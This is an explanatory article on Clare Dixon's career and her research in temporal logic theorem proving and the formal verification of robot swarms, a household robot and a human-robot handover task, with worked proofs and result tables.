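# Clare Dixon: from temporal logic to the verification of autonomous robots

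## Clare Dixon's career and the logic she works in

Clare Dixon is Professor of Computer Science at the University of Manchester, where she leads the Autonomy and Verification research group. She studies temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time. She uses it for formal verification, which mathematically analyses all behaviours of a system's model to show that the model meets a stated requirement. For about the first fifteen years of her research, she worked on making computers prove statements of temporal logic automatically. Since 2009 she has also applied such methods to robots, including swarms of small machines, a household assistant and a robot that hands parts to a human co-worker. According to the University of York's *Lecturers* page for a course on verifying autonomous systems, she is well known for automated reasoning for non-classical logics.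 These extend ordinary true-or-false reasoning with notions such as time, knowledge or belief.

### Degrees and posts

Dixon took a first-class degree in mathematics and management sciences at the University of Hull in 1986. According to her personal statement on the University of Liverpool's *Clare Dixon* profile, she then taught mathematics in a rural secondary school abroad for a couple of years and worked as a software engineer for two more. She then returned to study at the University of Manchester. The University of Liverpool's older *Clare Dixon* page lists an MSc in Systems Design in 1992 and a PhD in computer science, on automatic proof in temporal logic, in 1995.

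From 1995 to 2000 she held research posts at Manchester Metropolitan University. The University of Liverpool lists these as research fellow and then research lecturer, while the University of Manchester gives the same dates but lists them as postdoctoral researcher and senior research fellow. Her most frequent co-author, Michael Fisher, had been at Manchester Metropolitan since April 1993 and left for Liverpool in January 2001 to head the Logic and Computation research group, according to his University of Liverpool career page, *Personal Background*. Dixon became a lecturer at Liverpool and joined the group the same year.

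Liverpool promoted her to senior lecturer in 2004, and she stayed in that grade for more than a decade. In September 2014, the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project announced a best paper award for her work on the household robot. She became a Reader soon afterwards. A speaker's note for an Oxford talk, *Verification and Validation of Robot Assistants*, describes her as Reader and head of Liverpool's Robotics and Autonomous Systems group, which she led from 2015 to 2017.

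The year Dixon became a professor at Liverpool is uncertain. The university's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)* was part of its submission to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research. It names her as one of three women promoted to professor during the assessment period, in a department that had only one female professor in 2014, but gives no year. On her Manchester page, *Clare Dixon*, she writes that she was Professor at Liverpool until June 2020. A University of York spring school programme from March 2019 lists her as "Dr" beside several colleagues listed as "Prof.", which suggests she was promoted between those dates, though programme titles are weak evidence. Her Liverpool profile has "Prof" above her name but gives her post as "Reader", presumably because nobody updated the entry. She moved to Manchester in mid-2020 and remained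 an honorary professor at Liverpool until 2023.

### Groups and conferences at Liverpool

At Liverpool, Dixon belonged first to the Logic and Computation group and later to the Verification group and the Robotics and Autonomous Systems group, a change that reflects the shift in her work. Her old Liverpool page, *Clare Dixon*, lists her in both later groups. The Verification group studied how hard verification problems are and designed algorithms for them using automata and game theory, according to a departmental brochure, the University of Liverpool's *Our Research* (2018). The robotics group worked on verifying social robots and autonomous vehicles and, separately, on how software agents share knowledge when they have no common vocabulary. Dixon was also deputy director of the Verification Laboratory and directed postgraduate research for her school, according to the University of Liverpool's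 *Professional Activities* page.

According to the department's Research Excellence Framework submission, Dixon and Fisher initially led its logic-based work on trustworthy and explainable AI. Their grants included a £1.1 million share of a £5.24 million programme on the software of sensor systems. After they left, the department made the verification of AI a priority for the next five years and planned three new lectureships to help lead it.

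Dixon moved between the logic and robotics communities and edited conference proceedings for both. She and Karl Tuyls edited the papers of TAROS 2015 (Towards Autonomous Robotic Systems), a British robotics conference that Liverpool hosted that September. In 2017 she edited the proceedings of FroCoS (Frontiers of Combining Systems), a logic conference in Brasília, with Marcelo Finger. Her committee work also covered both fields. For 2018 alone, Dixon lists in *Activities* the programme committees of a major conference on automated reasoning and of a symposium on distributed robots, as well as a workshop on checking autonomous systems that she co-chaired.

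### Where robots enter the publication record

Dixon's earliest publication listed in dblp, the computer science bibliography, is a 1993 Manchester technical report on resolution, a proof method, in temporal logic. For the next fifteen years, the listed titles concern proof methods for logics of time and knowledge, with some applications to security protocols. Her first listed paper on robots is a 2009 article on foraging robots, written with Abdelkader Behdenna and Fisher. Its title begins "Deductive verification", so she came to robots with the proof methods she already had. Papers on robot swarms followed from 2010 and on the household robot from 2014.

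Dixon continued to publish on temporal logic alongside her work on robots. In 2009 she also published, with Lan Zhang and Ullrich Hustadt, a refined proof method for a branching-time logic, in which each moment can have several possible futures. In 2014 she published the household robot paper and a longer journal article on the same branching-time method. In 2017 she published a tool for translating the robot's rules and a study of theorem proving for temporal logic with numerical time limits. Her most recent entry in the dblp bibliography, from 2025, is about a temporal logic with probabilities. By November 2025, dblp listed 43 journal items and 68 conference papers by her.

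Her co-authors divide roughly the same way. Hustadt, Boris Konev and Cláudia Nalon appear mostly on the logic papers, while Matt Webster and Louise Dennis appear mostly on those about robots and software agents. Fisher appears on both. A few papers fit neither group, including a series from 2012 to 2015 with Frans Coenen and others on predicting how sheet metal springs back after forming.

### "Always", "eventually" and "next"

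The temporal logic in most of this work treats time as an endless sequence of separate moments, like the frames of a film that has a beginning and no end. At each moment every basic statement, such as "the fridge door is open", is either true or false. Ordinary logic can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", but only within a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that reach across moments. For any statement p:

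- "always p", written □p, is true at a moment if p is true then and at every later moment;
- "eventually p", written ♦p, is true at a moment if p is true then or at some later moment;
- "next p", written ○p, is true at a moment if p is true at the one immediately after it.

"Always" and "eventually" can each be defined in terms of the other, since p always holds exactly when it is not the case that p eventually fails. "Next" relates both to single steps. For example, p always holds exactly when p holds now and always holds from the next moment on. Proof methods rely heavily on this unfolding because it turns a claim about endless time into a claim about the present moment and a claim about the time after it.

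A household robot gives these operators something to talk about. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, an invited talk, uses the Care-O-bot, a mobile "robot butler" that the University of Hertfordshire runs in an ordinary-looking house full of sensors. One of its rules concerns the tray on which it carries things. If the tray is up and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray and turns the light white. In a simplified model where the rule fires at once, its first step reads

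□((tray_raised ∧ tray_empty) ⇒ ○ light_yellow),

or in words, whenever the tray is up and empty, the light is yellow at the next moment.

Requirements on such a robot fall into two broad classes. A safety requirement rules out something bad. Among the failures Dixon lists is a robot that spills a hot drink on someone, and the matching requirement is □¬spills_drink. A liveness requirement demands that something good happens in the end. Dixon also mentions a robot that does not go to the kitchen when told, and to exclude this one can write

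□(told_to_go_to_kitchen ⇒ ♦ in_kitchen).

Watching the robot can show that it has violated the safety requirement, because a drink is spilt at a specific moment, but it can never show that the robot has violated the liveness requirement, because a robot that has delayed for an hour may still set off in the next minute. Showing that requires an argument about an entire endless run, for instance that the robot has entered a cycle of actions in which it never sets off for the kitchen. The liveness requirement is also weaker than a householder would like, since a robot that arrives days later still satisfies it. Engineers therefore often require the event to happen within a time limit, and the 2017 work on numerical time limits dealt with a logic that can express this directly.

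### Model checking and state explosion

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in a survey that Dixon co-wrote, argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct, or to give a certifying body sufficient evidence. Tests cover only the runs that somebody thought of or a generator produced, while formal verification covers every run of the model. Dixon has worked with two methods of formal verification.

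Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model. A state is a complete snapshot of the model, including where the robot is, whether the tray is up, and which rule is running. The user supplies the model and a property, and the program either confirms the property or returns a counterexample. The counterexample is a run that breaks the property, and an engineer can follow it step by step to find out what went wrong.

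The Care-O-bot's fridge rule shows how a model checker's answer depends on the exact requirement being checked. Under the rule, if the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted the user, the robot should drive to the living room and say "The fridge door is open!" Dixon and her colleagues used a model checker to test this as a liveness requirement, which stated that if the door is open and the user has not been alerted, the robot will eventually be in the living room and, then or later, give the message. The checker returned false after 11.1 seconds. When they added the condition that the robot's scheduler has selected the fridge rule, it returned true after 12.3 seconds.

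The scheduler is the likely reason for the difference. The robot has 31 sets of rules, runs only one at a time and prefers those with higher priority. The fridge rule has priority 60 on a scale from 0 to 90, so others can run first, perhaps for ever. Once the fridge rule has started, nothing may interrupt it and the message follows. "False" in this case may mean that the requirement is too strict for a robot with competing duties, rather than that the robot has a fault, and somebody has to decide whether to change the rules or the requirement. "True" applies only to the model. Dixon's models cover the robot's high-level choices and leave out low-level control such as movement, so the proof assumes that a robot which sets off for the living room gets there.

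This model had 130,593 reachable states, which a computer can search in seconds, but the number of states can grow rapidly as a model gains detail or components. Each further yes-or-no fact can double it, and seventeen independent facts allow 131,072 combinations. Two such robots, if their states did not depend on each other, would have about 17 billion joint states. This growth, called state explosion, sets the practical limit on model checking.

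The usual remedy is to leave details out of the model. For the household robot, Dixon and her colleagues dropped some of the timing, and she concedes that the model did not represent timing details well. If an abstraction merges situations that differ in reality, the model may contain runs that the real robot could never produce. Someone must therefore examine each counterexample to see whether it is a real problem or a side effect of the simplification.

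### Theorem proving

Theorem proving means deriving a requirement from a logical description of the system by rules of inference. There is no tour of the states. The engineer writes the system itself as a set of temporal formulas, and the prover shows that the requirement follows from them. Suppose that two formulas describe the robot:

□(told_to_go_to_kitchen ⇒ ○ moving)

□(moving ⇒ ○ in_kitchen)

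One can prove by contradiction that a robot told to go to the kitchen eventually gets there. Suppose somebody tells the robot to go and it is never in the kitchen from then on. By the first formula, it is moving one moment later, and by the second, it is in the kitchen one moment after that. This contradicts the assumption, so the requirement holds in every run that fits the description, even if the description leaves other facts about the house open.

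Proof is attractive because it can cover infinitely many states at once. With a richer logic, it can also cover a group of robots of any size, whereas a model checker would ordinarily need a new search for each size. The difficulty is finding the proof. Deciding whether a formula with these three operators is true in every possible run is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the formula's length. Richer logics are even harder, and for some of them no algorithm can settle every case. Model checkers had meanwhile become more popular, and in 2006 Dixon, Fisher and Konev titled a conference paper "Is There a Future for Deductive Temporal Verification?"

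## Proving statements about time automatically

In her doctoral thesis, "Strategies for Temporal Resolution", Dixon aimed to make one step of an existing proof method practical. Michael Fisher had published the method in "A Resolution Method for Temporal Logic" (1991). One of its rules applied only to groups of formulas that together force something to hold forever, so a program had to find such a group before it could use the rule. In the same paper, Fisher suggested using graph theory to find these groups. Dixon took up the idea in her master's thesis (1992) and her first conference paper, "A Graph-Based Approach to Resolution in Temporal Logic" (1994).

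She wrote the 1994 paper with Fisher and Howard Barringer, a Manchester computer scientist who had specified a lift system in temporal logic in 1985. In his list of students on the University of Liverpool's *Teaching* page, Fisher describes himself only as "involved in" supervising her, and he had moved to Manchester Metropolitan University before she finished, so somebody at the University of Manchester presumably supervised her too. That may have been Barringer, but this is a guess. When Dixon and Fisher wrote a paper for Barringer's sixtieth birthday, they discussed his lift system and did not mention supervision.

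Fisher's list dates the thesis to October 1996, but Dixon gives 1995, and the two later cited it as December 1995. The list also gives another student's 2003 thesis the same title as Dixon's, probably by a copying error, so 1995 is more likely to be right.

### Three kinds of clause and two kinds of resolution

Resolution, which J. A. Robinson proposed for classical logic in 1965, has a single rule. It combines "the tray is down or the light is yellow" with "the light is not yellow or the robot is moving" to derive "the tray is down or the robot is moving". To prove a statement, a program assumes its opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction or can derive nothing new. Fisher pointed out that the rule fails when applied naively to statements about time. "The light is yellow" and "at the next moment the light is not yellow" look like opposites, but both can be true.

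Clausal temporal resolution therefore starts by sorting out which moment each statement is about. Fisher, Dixon and Peim (2001), in *Clausal Temporal Resolution*, rewrite any formula into three kinds of clause:

- an initial clause, such as start ⇒ (a ∨ b), constrains the first moment;
- a step clause, such as (a ∧ b) ⇒ ○(c ∨ d), constrains the next moment, given the present one;
- a sometime clause, such as a ⇒ ♦b, requires something to happen eventually.

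The symbol "start" is true only at the first moment, and each clause applies at every moment. The translation gives new names to complicated parts of the formula and adds clauses that link each name to the part it stands for. A formula of length n produces at most 11n + 1 clauses, which can all be true together exactly when the original formula can be true.

Step resolution applies the classical resolution rule within one moment. From a ⇒ ○(c ∨ p) and b ⇒ ○(d ∨ ¬p) it derives (a ∧ b) ⇒ ○(c ∨ d). If the program derives a ⇒ ○false, a makes the next moment impossible, so the program adds clauses that forbid a at the first moment and at all later ones. This carries contradictions back from later moments to earlier ones, and the proof is complete when the program derives start ⇒ false.

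Temporal resolution deals with the sometime clauses. Suppose that C ⇒ ♦l, so that C requires l to happen eventually, and that A ⇒ ○□¬l, so that A keeps l false at every later moment. The rule derives

C ⇒ (¬A) W l,

where W means "unless": once C has held, A must stay false unless l happens. The program turns this conclusion into clauses and returns to step resolution.

Fisher and his co-authors proved that the method always stops and that it finds a contradiction whenever there is one. Their proof uses a graph whose nodes are the possible moments. Step resolution removes nodes that have no possible successor, and temporal resolution removes nodes from which a required event can never be reached. If the clauses contradict each other, these removals eventually empty the graph.

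### A complete proof

Suppose that p holds at the start, that p always implies p at the next moment, and that somebody requires "eventually not p". The clauses are:

1. start ⇒ p
2. p ⇒ ○p
3. start ⇒ x
4. x ⇒ ♦¬p

Here x is a new name for the requirement, because this version of the normal form does not allow "start" on the left of a sometime clause. Step resolution finds nothing to do, since no two of the first three clauses contain opposites on the right. (The full method also adds clauses for "still waiting for ¬p", which this proof does not need.)

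The program now looks for clauses that would keep ¬p from ever happening. Clause 2 is enough by itself. If p holds now, it holds at the next moment, where clause 2 applies again, and so on without end. The search returns the loop p, which means that p ⇒ ○□p. Temporal resolution between this loop and clause 4 gives x ⇒ (¬p) W ¬p, which amounts to x ⇒ ¬p. At the first moment this becomes:

5. start ⇒ (¬x ∨ ¬p)
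6. start ⇒ ¬x, from 1 and 5
7. start ⇒ false, from 3 and 6

The assumptions contradict each other, so whenever p holds at the start and always carries over to the next moment, p holds forever. This is a proof by induction, with clause 1 as the base case and clause 2 as the step. Step resolution alone could never finish the proof, because it would have to check every future moment in turn.

### Searching for loops

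Loops are rarely as easy to find as this one. In an example from Fisher and his co-authors, a leads to b and p, while b leads to a and p. It takes both facts to keep p true forever, and the program first has to derive "a leads to b" from two other clauses.

A naive search combines the step clauses in every possible way. It discards each combination that does not guarantee p at the next moment, then repeatedly discards those that do not lead back into the remaining set. With m step clauses there are 2<sup>m</sup> combinations, so twenty clauses give more than a million. If the clauses contain n basic statements, the work is on the order of 2<sup>2m+n</sup>.

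Dixon's breadth-first search, published between 1996 and 1998, builds combinations only as needed. If the example with a and b gains a clause by which c leads only to p, the first pass collects a, b and c, the conditions that guarantee p at the next moment. The second pass keeps only those that also guarantee a, b or c at the next moment. It drops c and keeps a and b, which lead to each other. A third pass changes nothing, so the search stops and returns the loop "a or b". If a pass leaves no conditions, there is no loop.

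Fisher and colleagues state that refined searches improve average performance but not the worst case. They gave no timings and left experiments to future work. Dixon also published ways of discarding irrelevant clauses before the search. *An Algorithm for Guiding Clausal Temporal Resolution* (Fernandez-Gago, Fisher and Dixon, 2001) still described temporal resolution as the most computationally demanding part of the method and proposed a further algorithm to guide it.

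Timings became available once others had built provers. Ullrich Hustadt and Boris Konev, at Liverpool, wrote TRP++, a prover for this logic. It treats moments as numbers, so "p at the start" becomes p(0) and a step clause relates x to x + 1. TRP++ can then do most of its work by ordinary classical resolution. Dixon had shown in 2000 that step resolution could also carry out the loop search.

Dixon and Fisher (2014) ran TRP++ on five-floor versions of Barringer's lift in *On and On the Temporal Way*, their paper for his birthday, and reported the times in seconds.

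| Requirement | One call button per floor | Separate up and down buttons |
|---|---|---|
| The doors are open on at most one floor | 0.03 | 1.64 |
| A lift with no requests stays where it is | 0.12 | 6.76 |
| The lift eventually answers every call from a floor | 6.15 | 24.89 (up), 55.71 (down) |
| The lift eventually answers every request made inside it | 12.3 | unfinished after an hour |

For a single floor, the prover could settle the last requirement in 13.91 seconds even with separate buttons. With two lifts, proofs took very long. Adding a second button on each floor was enough to prevent the prover from settling one requirement, in a system far simpler than a household robot. Dixon and Fisher concluded that such systems need a more compact description than plain temporal logic allows.

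### Is there a future for deductive temporal verification?

Dixon, Fisher and Konev had by then spent several years on such descriptions. They started from the observation that model checkers worked in practice and people largely ignored proof, even though model checking is in theory as hard as theorem proving for this logic. In 2002, Demri and Schnoebelen had explained this success by showing that the formulas people check in practice tend to belong to simple classes. In *Is There a Future for Deductive Temporal Verification?* (2006), Dixon, Fisher and Konev asked whether proof could also require little computation for a suitably simple class.

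They chose a class that can describe Büchi automata, which much of model checking relies on. A Büchi automaton moves between finitely many states as it reads an endless sequence of symbols, and it accepts the sequence if it can keep returning to certain states forever. To check a system, a model checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement, then tests whether it accepts anything. Ordinary temporal clauses describe the moves easily but need many formulas to state that the automaton is in exactly one state at a time, so the three authors built that constraint into the logic.

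One of their examples has three states. The machine starts in state 1, where it can stay or move to state 2. From state 2 it moves to state 3 and stays there. It must visit state 2 again and again. The loop search begins with states 1 and 3 and drops state 1 because it can lead to state 2. Temporal resolution then rules out state 3 because the machine could never leave it. State 2 leads only to state 3, so step resolution rules it out as well. State 1 can now lead only to itself. A second loop search detects this, which leaves no possible starting state, so the automaton accepts nothing.

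For an automaton with n states and m symbols, the whole procedure takes time of the order of n³ × m. The authors therefore believed that deductive verification could succeed on such problems, and they expected good implementations to do much better than the worst case. The paper contains no experiments. Because n is the number of states in the whole automaton, the method is still subject to state explosion.

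A year later, *Tractable Temporal Reasoning* (Dixon, Fisher and Konev, 2007) allowed several "exactly one" groups side by side. The work required then depends on the product of the group sizes, doubled for each statement outside the groups. For example, suppose three lifts must each be at exactly one of ten floors. Thirty separate yes-or-no statements would allow about a billion combinations, but three groups of ten allow only a thousand. Each additional lift still multiplies the total by ten. Dixon, Fisher and Konev also developed a version with limits such as "at most two of these". In experiments it beat other provers of a similar type when the limits covered many statements, though it had to list the permitted states explicitly and keep many of them in memory.

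Konev's other line of work with Dixon replaced separate statements about each lift with general ones about all lifts. This requires first-order temporal logic, which can express "for every x". The full logic is too hard to automate, so Konev, Degtyarev and colleagues (2005) worked with the monodic fragment, in which a formula under a temporal operator may refer to at most one unspecified object. Much of the proof again reduces to classical resolution. However, a single check inside the proof may never finish, and a prover that waited for it could miss a proof that exists elsewhere. Hustadt and Michel Ludwig solved this problem in their prover TSPASS, which guarantees that every possible inference is eventually made. Dixon, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Practical First-Order Temporal Reasoning*, then combined the two ideas in a logic for systems with infinitely many states, including ones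 whose messages arrive late. Dixon later used first-order temporal logic for groups of robots.

### Knowledge, branching time and modal logic

Dixon reviewed this research, which she credited to many people, in a short 2021 paper, *Theorem Proving Using Clausal Resolution: From Past to Present*. She summarized the approach as translating the problem into a normal form and then resolving only clauses that concern the same world. A world is a moment in temporal logic, but it can also be a situation that somebody considers possible, so she and her colleagues could extend the method to other logics.

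Dixon's first extension was to knowledge. With Fisher and Michael Wooldridge, a specialist in systems of interacting software agents, Dixon published proof methods for temporal logics of knowledge from 1996 to 1998. In these logics, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the real one. A lift could then have a rule not to visit a floor if it knows another lift is going there. Dixon tried the logic on security protocols and on the board game Cluedo, in which players work out who committed a murder from what the others reveal. *Clausal resolution in a logic of rational agency* (Dixon, Fisher and Bolotov, 2002) combined branching time with belief, which, unlike knowledge, can be false.

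In branching time, "some next moment has p" and "some next moment has ¬p" conflict only if they refer to the same moment. Dixon, Hustadt and the doctoral student Lan Zhang therefore attached an index to each such claim to record which future it concerns. Their project ran from December 2006 to November 2009, with Hustadt as principal investigator. According to the University of Liverpool's *Practical Reasoning Approaches for Web Ontologies and Multi-Agent Systems* page, Zhang's program CTL-RP was the first working resolution prover for computation tree logic, the standard logic of branching time. It runs on top of SPASS, an existing prover for classical logic. In the team's own comparison, CTL-RP consistently outperformed other provers for computation tree logic.

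Cláudia Nalon completed a doctorate at Liverpool in 2004 on logics in which time and knowledge interact, for instance because agents never forget. She, Hustadt and Dixon later turned to modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly", in which a statement is necessary if it holds in all worlds reachable from the present one. Their prover KSP, first published in 2016, handles the basic modal logic K, which places no conditions on which worlds are reachable from which. It labels each clause with its depth, the number of steps from the starting world, to avoid trying to combine clauses that cannot interact. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence published an abridged report on KSP in 2017.

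Other modal logics add conditions, for example that every world can reach itself. Instead of writing a new prover for each logic, Dixon, Nalon, Hustadt and Fabio Papacchini translated problems from these logics into K. They began in 2021 and soon covered all fifteen logics of the "modal cube", a standard family that includes K, hence the title of their 2023 evaluation, "Buy One Get 14 Free". In 2024 they published a way to construct a model from the clauses that remain when a prover finds no contradiction. The model gives the user a concrete situation in which all the clauses are true, much as a model checker returns a counterexample.

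## Checking robot swarms, a household robot and a robot co-worker

Dixon's first work on robots was *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, which she and Fisher wrote in 2005 with Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and two others. The University of Liverpool's *Robotics* page lists it among the results of a collaboration with the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The earliest of her robot papers in dblp is a 2009 article on foraging.

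A robot swarm is a group of simple, often identical robots that work together, usually without an overall controller. Each robot reacts only to its neighbours and surroundings, and the behaviour of the whole swarm emerges from these reactions. Winfield, Sa and colleagues pointed out that this overall behaviour is very difficult to specify in terms of what the individual robots do. They explored using temporal logic to specify and possibly prove it, with a simplified wireless-connected swarm as their example.

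### The alpha algorithm

The 2009 article used theorem proving, but for their next study of a wireless swarm Dixon and Winfield turned to model checking. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards temporal verification of swarm robotic systems*, chose an algorithm that engineers had already tested on real robots. This was the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. As Dixon (2015), in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, explains, it relies only on local information about wireless connections. Each robot follows three rules:

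- By default, it moves forward in its current direction.
- When it loses a connection and has fewer than α connections left, it turns back by 180 degrees.
- When it regains a connection, it turns in a random direction.

The designer chooses the number α. The requirement is connectedness, which means that all the robots are eventually connected.

The algorithm does not guarantee this. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emerging Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reproduced the negative result with the model checker NuSMV. They credit the original result to earlier work in temporal logic, presumably the 2012 paper.

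A swarm can split even when every robot follows the rules. Suppose α is 2 and six robots form two triangles joined by a single link, with one triangle heading east and the other west. When the link breaks, the robot at each end still has two connections, so neither turns back. On open ground the two triangles then move apart forever. If α were 3, both robots would turn round. A designer can use a failing run like this to adjust the algorithm.

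State explosion limits such checks to a few robots. On an eight-by-eight grid with four possible headings, one robot has 256 combinations of position and heading, and three robots have almost 17 million. Antuña and colleagues reduced the number by recording positions relative to a reference instead of on the whole grid, since a group of robots behaves the same way wherever it is. Their model had about a hundredth as many states.

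An ordinary model checker also considers every way a robot could randomly turn, without regard to probability, so one unlucky sequence of turns, however improbable, can make a requirement false. For a swarm of foraging robots, Dixon, Fisher and Savas Konur therefore used probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a requirement is to hold. Each robot in their model rests, searches, grabs food, deposits it or heads home, and it changes activity according to probabilities and time limits. Dixon notes that a model can count the robots in each activity if it doesn't need to distinguish between them. Ignoring time limits, ten robots with five activities have 9,765,625 individual combinations but only 1,001 different sets of counts.

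### From n robots to any number

Each of these checks applies to a swarm of a particular size. In her 2020 talk, Dixon asked how anyone could be sure that a property verified for n robots would still hold for n + 1. Checking more sizes one at a time cannot prove that the property holds for every size, because the number of possible sizes is unlimited.

One answer came from her work with Georgios Kourtis and Fisher on systems in which a leader directs any number of identical followers. Kourtis, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Parameterized verification of leader/follower systems via first-order temporal logic*, designed a language for describing such systems and an automatic translation into a tractable form of first-order temporal logic. A description might include the formula

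∀x □(asked(x) ⇒ ○ replied(x)),

which means that every follower replies at the moment after the leader asks. A prover can reason about x without knowing how many followers there are, so its conclusion holds for three followers or three thousand.

Some requirements, however, depend on numbers. Suppose a group adopts a decision when more than half of its n members vote for it, and each member votes only once. If y members vote for one decision and z for another, adopting both would require 2y > n and 2z > n. Then y + z > n, which is impossible because there are only n votes. This argument works for every n, but it uses arithmetic rather than temporal logic.

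In *Parameterized Verification of Leader/Follower Systems via Arithmetic Constraints* (2024), Kourtis, Dixon and Fisher therefore translated a variant of their language into formulas about whole numbers, which track how many followers are in each state. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together, then checks the formulas. They cover any number of followers, but only for a number of time steps that the user fixes in advance, so the check would miss a fault that first appears after that. The researchers used the method to verify three consensus protocols, by which machines in distributed databases and low-power wireless networks agree on a decision.

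The examples in both papers are network protocols, and a typical swarm has no leader, so this work answers Dixon's question for a related class of systems. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) had directly shown how to verify a requirement for a swarm of any size by checking a single abstract model, potentially a much smaller one. They tried the technique on the alpha algorithm.

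### The Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project

Dixon's work on robots that share a home or workplace with people grew out of the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project, which received public funding from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. *Can you trust your robotic assistant?* (Amirabdollahian, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2013) describes the project's plan to combine formal verification, simulation-based testing and evaluation by users. According to *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants* (Dixon, 2015), Liverpool did the formal verification, the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran the simulations, and the University of Hertfordshire worked with users.

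Matt Webster was Dixon's main partner on the Liverpool side of the project. According to his own publication list, he wrote his doctoral thesis at Liverpool in 2008 on formal models of reproduction, from computer viruses to artificial life, and then worked on verifying unmanned aircraft. He was first author on the project's earliest model of the household robot and on its main paper about the robot co-worker.

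Kerstin Eder, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, worked on simulation-based testing, a method that designers of microchips and aircraft electronics use widely. Kerstin Dautenhahn's research group at Hertfordshire contributed the household robot, the house it operates in and experience of experiments with people. In one Hertfordshire experiment, 40 people carried out tasks with a robot that either worked properly or appeared faulty. Its errors affected how reliable and trustworthy they thought it was, but did not seem to affect whether they followed its instructions. This makes it more important to check the robot beforehand, because users may not protect themselves from its errors.

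### The household robot

The Care-O-bot has 31 sets of rules, which its developers call behaviours. Each behaviour has a priority and a flag that determines whether a more urgent behaviour may interrupt it.

Webster, Dixon and their colleagues first described these behaviours in Brahms, a language that NASA had used to model teams of astronauts and robots. They then used an existing program to translate the description for a model checker. *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) describes this approach in more detail. The first Brahms models had at least 652,573 states, partly because the translation carried over features of Brahms that the robot did not need. The models also left out priorities and interruptions.

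For the second attempt, described in *The fridge door is open* (2014), Dixon, Webster and colleagues translated the behaviours by hand into NuSMV's input language. One variable records which behaviour the scheduler has selected, and others record which one is running and which step it has reached. The fridge sensor, doorbell and other sensors can change at any moment. The team dropped delays of a minute or less and represented an hour's wait in steps of 15 minutes. This gave the model of 130,593 reachable states, on which the team checked seven requirements, including the two about the fridge.

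| Requirement | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge door is open and the robot has not alerted the user, it eventually goes to the living room and gives the message | false | 11.1 |
| The same, once the scheduler has selected the fridge behaviour | true | 12.3 |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | false | 7.7 |
| The same, if the scheduler eventually selects the kitchen behaviour | false | 9.3 |
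| If somebody is on the sofa with the television on and the robot's goal of watching television has been off for an hour, it eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching | false | 11.6 |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot's internal record then shows this | true | 6.4 |
| If a fridge alert falls due while the robot is going to the kitchen and not moving its tray, it abandons the kitchen behaviour at the next moment | true | 6.9 |

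Dixon and colleagues blame the first failure on a competing duty, answering the door, which has priority 70 against the fridge alert's 60. The model allows somebody to close the fridge while the robot is at the front door. The robot then has no reason to give its message, so the failure is harmless. A delay alone would not make "eventually" false, since the robot could still give the message afterwards. The team ran NuSMV with counterexamples switched off and gave no specific failing run.

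The fourth requirement fails even though the scheduler has selected going to the kitchen, because that behaviour, unlike the fridge alert, is interruptible. The interruptible flag alone accounts for the difference between this result and the second.

On the new model, the team could not prove any of the requirements it had proved on the Brahms model. In the Brahms model, a simulated person did one thing at a time and the doorbell never rang, so two behaviours could not compete. A proof about the robot therefore depended heavily on assumptions about the household. The new model made weaker assumptions but did not represent the person.

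The work revealed one small bug, a wrongly set flag, which somebody found by reading the behaviours rather than by running the model checker. To build the model, the Liverpool team had to work closely with Hertfordshire to understand in detail how the robot selects and carries out its behaviours. This probably helps to find mistakes whatever the model checker returns. Dixon concedes that the seven requirements concern scheduling and amount to a sanity check. She thinks it would have been better to test what the robot is required to do.

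Translating behaviours by hand is slow and prone to error. In 2017 Paul Gainer, Dixon and colleagues published CRutoN, a program that translates a database of behaviours into input for NuSMV. Users can adjust parts of the translation and apply it to different sets of behaviours. CRutoN first produces an intermediate description, which could in principle also be used with other model checkers. The program depends on how the Care-O-bot makes decisions, so a robot with a different kind of scheduler would need another translator.

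### Warning people about interfering behaviours

People who live with the Care-O-bot can teach it new behaviours by combining existing actions on a screen. A new behaviour may stop an old one from running, or may never run itself. For example, somebody might teach the robot to go to the kitchen whenever the kettle is on. If a more urgent behaviour already sends it to the sofa under the same condition, the kitchen behaviour would have no effect.

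Dixon and her colleagues wrote an algorithm that compares the priorities and conditions of a new behaviour with those of the existing ones and warns the user of possible conflicts. It doesn't explore the robot's states, so it avoids state explosion.

They then asked people to teach the robot with and without these warnings. Participants rated the version with warnings significantly higher for helping them resolve inconsistencies in the instructions they had to carry out and understand how behaviours can interfere. Programming experience made no difference to the ratings, and the warnings did not make the system significantly easier or harder to use. The ratings are participants' own judgements, which are weaker evidence than a count of the conflicts they resolved correctly. The team, led by Kheng Lee Koay, called the work a proof of concept when they published it in 2021, according to the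 University of Hertfordshire's list of Dixon's publications.

### Handing over a table leg

The project's second robot, BERT 2, has a humanoid upper body and helps a person assemble a table at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Its most critical task is to hand over a table leg. It picks up the leg, holds it out and checks whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. It should let go only if all three conditions hold within a time limit.

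Webster, Western and colleagues examined this task with all three of the project's methods in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, which they posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2020. They set target success rates for handovers of 95% in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory. Whenever two methods disagreed, the researchers looked for the cause and corrected the models.

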